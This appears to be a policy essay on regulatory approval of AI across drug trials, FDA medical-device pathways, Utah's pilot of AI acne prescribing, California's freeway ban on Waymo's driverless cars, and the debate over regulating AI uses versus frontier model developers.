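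The expedited investigational new drug (IND) pilot is meant to make applications quicker to prepare. Companies will work with outside research institutions, which will review their plans and data, while the FDA examines each part of the application as it arrives. The FDA (2026) hopes to find problems early enough to avoid putting trials on hold. It will also test whether ethics reviews and hospital preparations can happen at the same time. The FDA still makes the final decision. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* says the agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December 2026.

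A pilot this small won't show much about the effect on safety, and it may exaggerate the time saved if mainly the best-prepared companies apply. The FDA has raised the possibility of formally accrediting institutions that show good judgement. It would then need to check that they stay independent, because they would advise companies on applications they also help assess.

In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*, Harpreet Singh, a former head of an FDA oncology division, said that most early-phase delays arise at trial sites. If so, a single ethics review and faster hospital contracts could save more time than a better application.

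### Watching trials as they happen

The FDA normally sees a trial's full results only after the company has collected, checked and analysed them. In a real-time trial, the agency would see data while patients were still in treatment, so it could spot a safety problem earlier and agree sooner on the company's next steps. Fierce Biotech's *Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil* reported in May 2026 that AstraZeneca and Amgen were taking part in a pilot of such trials.

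Repeated chances to declare success weaken the proof, though earlier access to data doesn't by itself. If a company checks its results at five evenly spaced points and can stop as soon as they pass the usual threshold, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Statisticians can prevent this by deciding before the trial starts to use stricter thresholds for the early checks. Real-time trials can't shorten the wait for a benefit to show in a slowly progressing disease.

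The FDA has also asked for information about a possible pilot that would use AI in early-phase trials to make decisions faster and better. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the request creates no new legal requirements.

### Can AI predictions replace experiments?

AI could save more time if regulators accepted its predictions in place of some experiments. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model. The company states the question it wants to answer and the exact job the model will do. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would cause. It plans tests that match the risk, carries them out and reports the results. Finally, the company and the FDA judge whether the model is good enough for that job.

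The FDA therefore assesses whether a model is credible for a particular use, not in general. A model used alone to decide which volunteers can go home without monitoring for a deadly reaction needs much stronger testing than one used to double-check a measurement that staff also make by hand.

Simulations of dosing and toxicity could replace some animal studies and help researchers choose the first human dose. Developers should validate a simulation by recording its predictions for unfamiliar compounds and then comparing them with what happened in people. The comparison should include drugs that looked safe in animals but harmed patients, since that is where a better method is most needed. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, is paying for such simulations through its CATALYST programme. The FDA issued draft guidance on alternatives to animal testing in March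 2026. For now, simulations can support the decision to start a human trial, but they don't show that a drug works in patients.

A synthetic control arm uses data from past patients in place of a comparison group. The company then doesn't have to recruit patients who won't receive the new drug, which matters most for rare diseases. But past patients may have been sicker or had worse care. If patients used to survive for 10 months and now survive for 13 because hospitals have improved, a useless drug would appear to add three months of life.

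To test the use of past patients as a comparison group, researchers can substitute them for the real comparison group in completed randomised trials and see whether the results match. They need to set their methods in advance and include trials of drugs that failed. The FDA's June draft accepts data on untreated patients as supporting evidence in some cases, mainly when doctors know the usual course of a disease well and the drug's effect is too large for bias or chance to explain.

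A safer option is to keep the randomised comparison group but make it smaller. A model predicts how each patient would do without the drug, and the analysis adjusts for those predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual outcomes, the trial needs about a quarter fewer patients. A poor model would not reduce the number of patients needed, but the comparison would still be fair because chance decided who received the drug.

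AI might also find new surrogate endpoints by detecting patterns in scans or blood tests that appear long before a patient gets better or worse. These could shorten human testing more than either of the other methods, but they are the hardest to validate. A pattern may predict which patients will die soon without showing whether a drug that changes it will keep them alive. To find out, researchers must compare drugs' effects on the pattern with their effects on survival across many randomised trials. Five trials with 10,000 patients between them provide only five such comparisons, so more computing power can't make up for a shortage of trials.

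Under the June draft, companies should preferably measure outcomes that matter directly to patients where feasible, and should give a scientific justification if they use a surrogate. The AI tool for liver biopsies that the FDA qualified in December 2025 helps pathologists score an existing measure, so it doesn't change this.

### The regulator's own capacity

The FDA needs enough reviewers to speed up approvals. Its workforce had shrunk by 4,550 as of April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's FDA Pick Heidi Overton Collapses Before Senate Vote*, which cites HHS. In January, the AP reported that the drug centre had lost nearly 20% of its staff to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations. By July the agency was hiring thousands of people, but new reviewers can't immediately replace specialists who have spent years on one disease.

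AI can take over some routine work. Elsa, an assistant the FDA gave its staff in June 2025, can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. Reviewers still have to check its output, because a summary that leaves out one serious reaction could mislead them. The FDA could measure the benefit by running such tools on old applications to see whether they find the problems reviewers found and how long the checking takes.

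Changes in leadership cause delays that extra reviewers can't fix. Fierce Biotech reported that under Makary, the FDA tended to reverse its earlier advice when deciding whether to approve a drug. A company that has designed a trial around that advice may need years to run another. In April 2025, Sara Brenner, then a senior FDA official, told staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. The agency approved the vaccine the next month with new restrictions.

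Policies announced informally are also easier to reverse. In July 2026, Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Makary resigned, told Congress that two journal articles by Makary and Prasad on other subjects were not FDA policy. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Representative Diana DeGette's complaint that companies plan over many years and can't redesign their studies without assurance that the rules will last. The one-trial default has a firmer basis because the FDA followed it with draft guidance, but the agency still has to finalise that guidance.

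In November, the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA commissioner the night before a Senate committee was due to vote. In *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA* (Lupkin, 2026), Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA deputy commissioner, said the state of the agency mattered more than who led it. He blamed its recent troubles on staff cuts, unfilled posts and political interference. On 30 November, the administration named Brenner to replace Diamantas as acting commissioner. Acting heads can typically serve only about seven months, and with Democrats taking over the Senate in January, the FDA may have a series of them until Trump's term ends. A company starting human trials now will probably need consistent advice from the agency for eight years or more.

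## How do approval rules affect medical AI and driverless cars?

Regulators of medical software and driverless cars have to judge the AI itself, which its maker may want to update every few weeks, whereas when AI helps to design a drug, they judge the drug. Under US law, much medical software needs permission before it can be sold, while carmakers certify their own vehicles and federal regulators act mostly after sale. The contrast is weaker in practice, because most medical AI has to pass a much easier test than a new drug does, and California requires permits before driverless cars can carry passengers.

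### Three routes to market for medical software

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and many in the lowest class need no review before sale. Other devices usually reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | What the company must show | AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 134 days |
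| De Novo | A new type of device, of low to moderate risk, is safe and effective | 40 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 | 349 days |

The FDA authorised 18 AI-enabled medical devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). The paper's counts add up to 1,614 authorisations, or about 1,195 distinct devices, since new versions of a product can appear separately. Three-quarters of the total are for radiology, and a quarter are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI that their users may not notice.

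The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which examined 952 submissions up to 2024. Only four were premarket approvals, so the 349-day figure is rough. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports somewhat longer medians for devices authorised in 2024 alone, at 151 days for 510(k) clearance and 372 for De Novo.

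A 510(k) review takes about half as long as the FDA's median drug review. The difference in time before the review is larger, because 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on patients, the slowest part of developing a drug.

The weakness of the 510(k) route is that each product only has to resemble an earlier one, which may have reached the market in the same way. Alshahrani cites research that traced many AI devices back through such chains to devices with no AI. De Novo devices can also start chains. Of the 40 De Novo devices, 22 created categories that later products used for 181 clearances. If the evidence for the first device was thin, the evidence for later ones may be too.

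### Updates and exemptions

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a software company may want to retrain its model on new data. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks each might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

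Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images doesn't fall. The company couldn't use that plan to start detecting tumours. The plan avoids repeated reviews, but it relies heavily on the test images. If a hospital's patients come to differ from the people in those images, an update could pass every test and still perform worse.

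Some decision-support software needs no authorisation because a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts it from device regulation. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional check the basis for its advice.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed the way it applies these limits. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software that gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce device requirements when only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes similar leniency for certain prediction software. Under its updated policy on wellness products, the FDA also doesn't intend to focus on products that measure blood glucose,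 blood pressure or oxygen levels if they meet certain criteria, the National Law Review (2026) reported. A watch that estimates blood pressure might qualify if it is sold for general fitness, but not if it is sold to diagnose hypertension.

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) considered the revisions more than minor in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, and thought it unusual that the FDA hadn't asked for public comment. Honigman argues in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the revisions add some flexibility without rewriting the earlier policies. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute identified two uses in radiology for which he thinks the FDA reversed its 2022 position. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that this could open the way for language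 models.

Exempt software can still do harm. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals adopted without FDA authorisation, is meant to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one evaluation the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Doctors could in principle have overruled the model, but that is hard to do when it misses a case, because no alert prompts them to check.

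### How much testing do AI devices get?

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Of these, 505 reported a clinical performance study, 218 reported none, and the information was missing for 180.

Many of these studies test the software on stored records, without affecting anyone's care. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that, of 717 radiology devices, 5% were tested prospectively and 8% were tested with a person using them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found only six randomised trials among 691 devices.

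In the strictest test, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. They found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any that a company didn't list there. Devices without a linked trial may still help patients.

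Some devices don't need a trial of that kind. For software that removes noise from a scan, a comparison on stored images may answer the main question. But accuracy on old records can't show whether software that tells doctors whom to treat will help patients, because that depends on whether doctors see the advice, believe it and act on it correctly.

### What recalls show

Two studies have examined whether poorly tested AI devices have more problems later. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for a few other characteristics, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of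 a recall.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern but were less certain about it. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study (only 17 devices) and 2.6% of those with one (only 13). In the full statistical model, a typical device had an estimated 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

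Recalls are also an imperfect measure of whether the AI works. Ren's team found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, so some recalls may have had little to do with the AI. Companies also can't recall a product for a fault nobody notices. If software misses a tumour, the patient's records may look much like those of a patient whose doctor missed it.

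Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. An expiring clearance would resemble accelerated approval for drugs, where late confirmatory trials have been a persistent problem. The advantage over the present system is that a company would lose its clearance if it didn't supply the data.

### Lessons from other medical devices

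Economists have used differences in device rules to study the effects of stricter and looser approval. Few of the devices involved AI, but the results are relevant to how regulators should treat AI.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared Europe and the United States on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the heart's arteries. Europe required less clinical evidence, so patients there could get more kinds of stent, and get them sooner, but their doctors knew less about how good each one was. Grennan and Town estimated the value of both effects from the stents hospitals chose and the prices they paid. They concluded that the US requirements were close to the best balance and that Europe would have gained from more testing before launch. Better evidence collection after launch could have brought further gains.

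European doctors also learned from trials that companies ran to enter the US market. Europe's lighter system therefore benefited from America's stricter one and might have performed worse without it. The result may not carry over to software, because a hospital can switch off a bad program more easily than a surgeon can remove a bad stent.

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than later entrants. That delay costs roughly 7% or more of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they found the delay harder to afford.

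Technical novelty explained little of the delay. Approval became noticeably faster once the FDA published clear guidelines on what it wanted to see, which suggests that much of the delay came from working out the requirements. AI devices show a similar gap. The median De Novo review takes about twice as long as the median 510(k) review, although this is partly because De Novo applies a more demanding test. Publishing the criteria early could shorten these reviews without lowering the standard.

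In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. More companies entered those markets, the number and quality of new products rose, and the medical procedures that used them became cheaper. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices didn't measurably increase, and for some types of device the rate of harm fell.

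One explanation for the fall is liability. US courts largely protect devices that have gone through premarket approval from lawsuits under state law. A company whose device moves to a lighter route loses much of that protection, so it has more reason to prevent harm. This fits Shavell's argument that liability can partly replace regulation when companies are able to pay. But the FDA chooses which devices to move and tends to pick types it already understands, so Rogers' results are good evidence for relaxing the rules on familiar devices but much weaker evidence for starting a new kind of AI in the lightest class.

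### Language models as medical devices

The FDA regulates a product according to what its maker intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. If another company uses the same model to build a product that adjusts insulin doses, that product is a device, and the company selling it has to seek authorisation.

The first known clearance of this kind went to UpDoc, whose software helps manage insulin for adults. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found that the FDA had cleared the software on 23 December 2025, six months before the company announced the clearance. According to UpDoc's announcement (2026), the software detects when a patient's blood glucose is drifting, changes the insulin dose within limits set by a doctor, and orders a follow-up test. It reached the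 market through 510(k) clearance, which required UpDoc to show that it was equivalent to an existing product, even though it communicates with patients in a new way.

Conventional tests work poorly for language models. A company can collect a representative set of X-rays to test software that looks for one kind of fracture. But a patient can say almost anything to a chatbot, and RAPS (2026) quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the usual way. A conversation can also drift from general information to advice that the patient acts on.

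In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that borrows from the training of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests, as a kind of exam, and would then have to show that it performs as intended in clinical use. The requirements would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, with software that gives a patient a risk score at the low end and software that prescribes medicine by itself at the high end.

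The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency already does this in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer devices for some chronic conditions without premarket authorisation, as part of a Medicare payment scheme. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that two of the four devices use generative AI and that all the companies must collect and report data on how their products perform.

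One of those two products helps adjust blood pressure medicine, and the other provides cognitive behavioural therapy. The exchange looks safer for the first, because a cuff will show within weeks whether a patient's blood pressure is under control. If someone's depression gets worse during therapy, it is hard to tell whether the software caused it. MedTech Dive reported that patient groups have asked for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

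### Two European laws for one device

In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a product that requires such an assessment under certain other laws, including the device law. Both laws therefore apply to diagnostic AI that needs a notified body's assessment.

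The device law requires clinical evidence that a program for detecting strokes works, and a plan for managing its risks. The AI Act adds requirements on training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Companies can cover both laws in one technical file and have one notified body assess it. They still have to satisfy two sets of definitions and standards, and notified bodies need staff who understand both.

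In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules. As part of it, EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. This gave companies more time but left medical devices subject to both the AI Act and EU medical device law.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further, revising the device law and stopping most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. The Commission could then add AI requirements to the device rules where it thought them necessary. The AI Act already treats cars this way, leaving the details to vehicle law.

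The case for this approach is that the same requirement can be useful in one field and pointless in another. An explanation of why software flagged a scan may help a radiologist, but a passenger in a driverless car has no time to read an explanation before the car brakes. The danger is that the Commission might remove the general requirements years before it writes specific ones. Medical device regulators have long experience with clinical evidence but much less with training data.

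### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah is testing a process for approving AI in stages. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by AI. Patients scan their faces and give their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months and specifies that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

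HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) sets out how the checks loosen:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them each week.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

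The first stage should reveal common mistakes, such as a tendency to misjudge severe acne, before they reach anyone. Like a small drug trial, it can't reliably reveal rare ones. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing even among the first 500 patients. In the third stage, a 10% sample would miss nine out of ten individual errors.

That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that patients also check in every week, and that those who don't improve go to a human clinician. The same schedule would be much riskier for a drug that occasionally causes liver failure. Utah has been more cautious with two other approved pilots, one for refilling medicines for long-term conditions and one for pelvic floor therapy.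 The companies running them need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

Utah appears to have learned from an earlier dispute. It had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions, and the state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. Utah kept that programme but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

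The pilot will show things that a laboratory test couldn't, including whether patients describe their symptoms accurately when no doctor is asking. But it has no comparison group, so if most patients' skin improves, Utah won't know whether they would have done better or worse with a dermatologist or an over-the-counter cream.

### Who decides whether a driverless car is safe?

Federal rules let manufacturers certify their own cars, including the driving software, so any approval requirement has to come from the states. States decide whether driverless cars can operate, and some require very little.

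California requires more. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and, to carry paying passengers, permission from the Public Utilities Commission. In November 2025, the DMV greatly enlarged the area open to Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, but Waymo still had to wait for the commission before starting in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Cities have little say, which frustrates some local politicians, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

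A state can use permits to limit driverless cars to a small rollout at first, but it can't establish how safe a car is before granting one. Human drivers kill about one person for every 100 million miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers, which is farther than any company could drive them on a test track.

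### The cost of waiting for a perfect car

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modelled these policies under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over several decades, waiting never saved a meaningful number of lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

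In a simplified example, most of the benefit of introducing driverless cars early comes from experience that makes later cars safer. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year. If driverless cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of all driving, they prevent 400 deaths a year, or 2,000 over five years. Suppose the experience from those years makes later cars 90% safer instead of 75%. Once those cars do half of all driving, the extra improvement prevents another 3,000 deaths every year.

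This is also the part of the model most open to challenge. Companies can learn from simulation and from test drives with a human at the wheel, so delaying public service might not slow improvement as much as it does in the model. Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. In the example, if a backlash delayed widespread use of the 90% safer cars by a year, an additional 18,000 people would die, compared with the 2,000 saved by starting early. A regulator that wants the long-term benefit therefore has a reason to be strict about failures that destroy trust, even if they are rare.

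### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Fortune reported in November that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so the mileage is still too low to draw firm conclusions about deaths, but it is enough to show a large difference in injuries, which are more common.

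The company carried out this analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads. However, the matching could be well off without erasing an advantage of 82%. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), an independent source, found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in the city had tripled in a year as it added cars.

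Driverless cars can perform well on average and still handle particular conditions badly. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and its cars soon had trouble with construction zones. It paused the service in May 2026 and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and work zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), freeway driving resumed in July.

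The fix didn't work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

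The case shows post-market oversight working fairly well. California acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. Waymo's city service, where its safety record is strongest, continued. The ban also added a requirement for returning to freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must first give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

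After the May incidents, Waymo changed its software and returned the cars to freeways, where they again exposed road workers to the same danger. If a state had demanded this evidence in July, it might have prevented the November incidents. Waymo had other repeated failures too, and in December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses.

Oversight after release suits driverless taxis better than it suits most medical AI. A taxi that drives into a construction zone is easy to see and is often filmed. One company owns the whole fleet, knows where every car is and can update them all. Hospitals run medical software on their own systems and patients, and may never learn which diagnoses were wrong. Of the 182 medical recalls in Lee's study, 108 were still unresolved when it ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A regulator that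 wants to rely less on approval for medical AI would first need a better way to find the software's mistakes.

### Payment, liability and workflow

Permission to sell a product doesn't mean people will use it. Alshahrani's figure of 1,614 authorisations covers what companies may sell, but it doesn't measure how many hospitals have bought these products or how often doctors use them.

Insurers' payment policies can affect both whether hospitals adopt medical AI and whether companies test its benefits. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers often cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help patients, so a company earns little from an expensive trial, and investors reward it for getting clearance quickly. Insurers could change this by paying more for products with proven benefits, even if the FDA's rules stayed the same. Where insurers pay nothing extra for AI,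 a hospital has to recover the cost some other way, such as by having each radiologist read more scans.

Doctors also have to consider who will be blamed. A doctor could be sued for following bad advice from software or for ignoring good advice. In Utah, every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. The state's agreement leaves patients free to sue the company if they are physically harmed. Responsibility is simpler for a driverless taxi because the company that built the driving system usually runs the service too, but it can still be disputed. Baron describes a lawsuit from a cyclist who was badly hurt when a passenger opened a Waymo's door in front of her.

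The product also has to fit into people's work. A program that finds fractures saves little time if a radiologist must still examine every image. One that raises too many alerts, as the Epic Sepsis Model did, can lead staff to ignore it. Driverless taxis have a similar problem when they lose access to some roads. Without freeways, a trip across Los Angeles can take much longer, and a passenger in a hurry may choose a human driver even if the driverless car is safer.

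## Can rules on uses deal with the dangers of frontier models?

Rules on uses can address much of the harm AI does through ordinary products, because each product has a known seller and often a regulator that already oversees it. They help less against criminals who use a model to attack computer systems, and very little against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Rules on developers can address those dangers earlier, but they are a poor way to prevent biased hiring. Neither kind of rule works well for models that anyone can download.

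### The case for regulating uses

The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A chatbot that invents a detail while helping with a novel does no damage, but an invented detail in a patient's records could be fatal. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* explains that, on this view, governments should regulate the products rather than the model itself.

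Sector regulators also know their fields and already have legal powers. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, argues that the US securities regulator is best placed to oversee algorithms that recommend investments, while the Federal Trade Commission has more experience with social media. In 2023, the US consumer finance regulator told lenders that a decades-old credit law already applied to their AI, so they had to avoid discrimination and explain refusals in detail. Diallo accepts that protection can be patchy when several agencies share responsibility for one product.

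The credit rule will still make sense when lenders switch to a different kind of AI. Rules on models age faster because they need technical definitions. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a compute threshold should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, and whether lost work counts twice if a training run fails and restarts. Many models also perform better when they get more computing power to think about an answer, which isn't training. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, sees a similar problem with proposals to pause AI that improves itself, since it is unclear whether they would cover a coding agent that makes a training process more efficient.

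Another argument is that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a certifier would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use. AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), says that a model's creator, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, can't rule out harmful uses. Howard warns that if creators were liable for those uses, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general tools. The investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in AI start-ups, draws a comparison with hammers, saying that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special regime for hammer makers.

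Rules on uses also work when the developer is abroad. Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, but a British regulator can still stop a British hospital from using one.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and see no need to treat it as a potential superintelligence. They would prepare for catastrophes mainly through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from them. They also warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

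*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response by the blogger oliviahelens, says that *AI as Normal Technology* may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. A Jotwell review notes that the original paper's argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much weight to give dangers that have not yet caused a catastrophe. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 make loss of control harder to dismiss, though none caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage.

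The argument about certification is weaker than it seems, because an evaluator can check whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen without declaring it safe for every purpose. A mechanic can likewise test a car's brakes without certifying that the car will never crash. Continuous evaluation would also need the developer's cooperation, so it is compatible with rules on developers.

### What happened to Britain's sector-led policy

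Britain adopted the use-based approach as national policy. Its March 2023 white paper set out five principles, including fairness, for regulators to apply in their own fields, according to the AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), the UK government still held that regulating uses was more effective for the large majority of AI systems. But it said that general-purpose models didn't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against the developers. It added that businesses using a model might be unable to find or fix its faults. It expected every country to eventually want binding rules on how companies design, develop and deploy the most capable models.

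Britain still has no such rules. The new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. RPC's *Part 1* says the bill was supposed to make companies' voluntary commitments binding, but the government delayed it, apparently to stay closer to US policy. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reported that the government left the bill out of its legislative programme of May 2026. According to Pinsent Masons, the programme did include a bill to let ministers suspend or change existing laws for controlled trials of new technologies, including medicines and AI.

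Three parliamentary committees criticised the government's approach in 2026. In January, the Treasury Committee said the government and the financial regulators were "not doing enough" about AI in finance (BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said British regulators had no power to test a model before release or block an unacceptably dangerous one (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

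In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed criticism, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and companies can refuse it access to a new model. The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training and delay or ban a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

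On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek that agreement before it introduces a domestic law.

Britain's experience is only modest evidence against rules on uses. The Treasury Committee complained that ministers and regulators had done too little in a field they already oversaw, a problem that more effort could fix. The other two committees described a problem that effort alone can't solve, because a medicines or banking regulator has no authority over how an AI company trains a model.

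### The case for regulating developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out an early and influential case for rules on developers. Their group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and think tanks. They gave three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own:

- A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither intended nor noticed.
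- Once a model is in wide use, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing it.
- Models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

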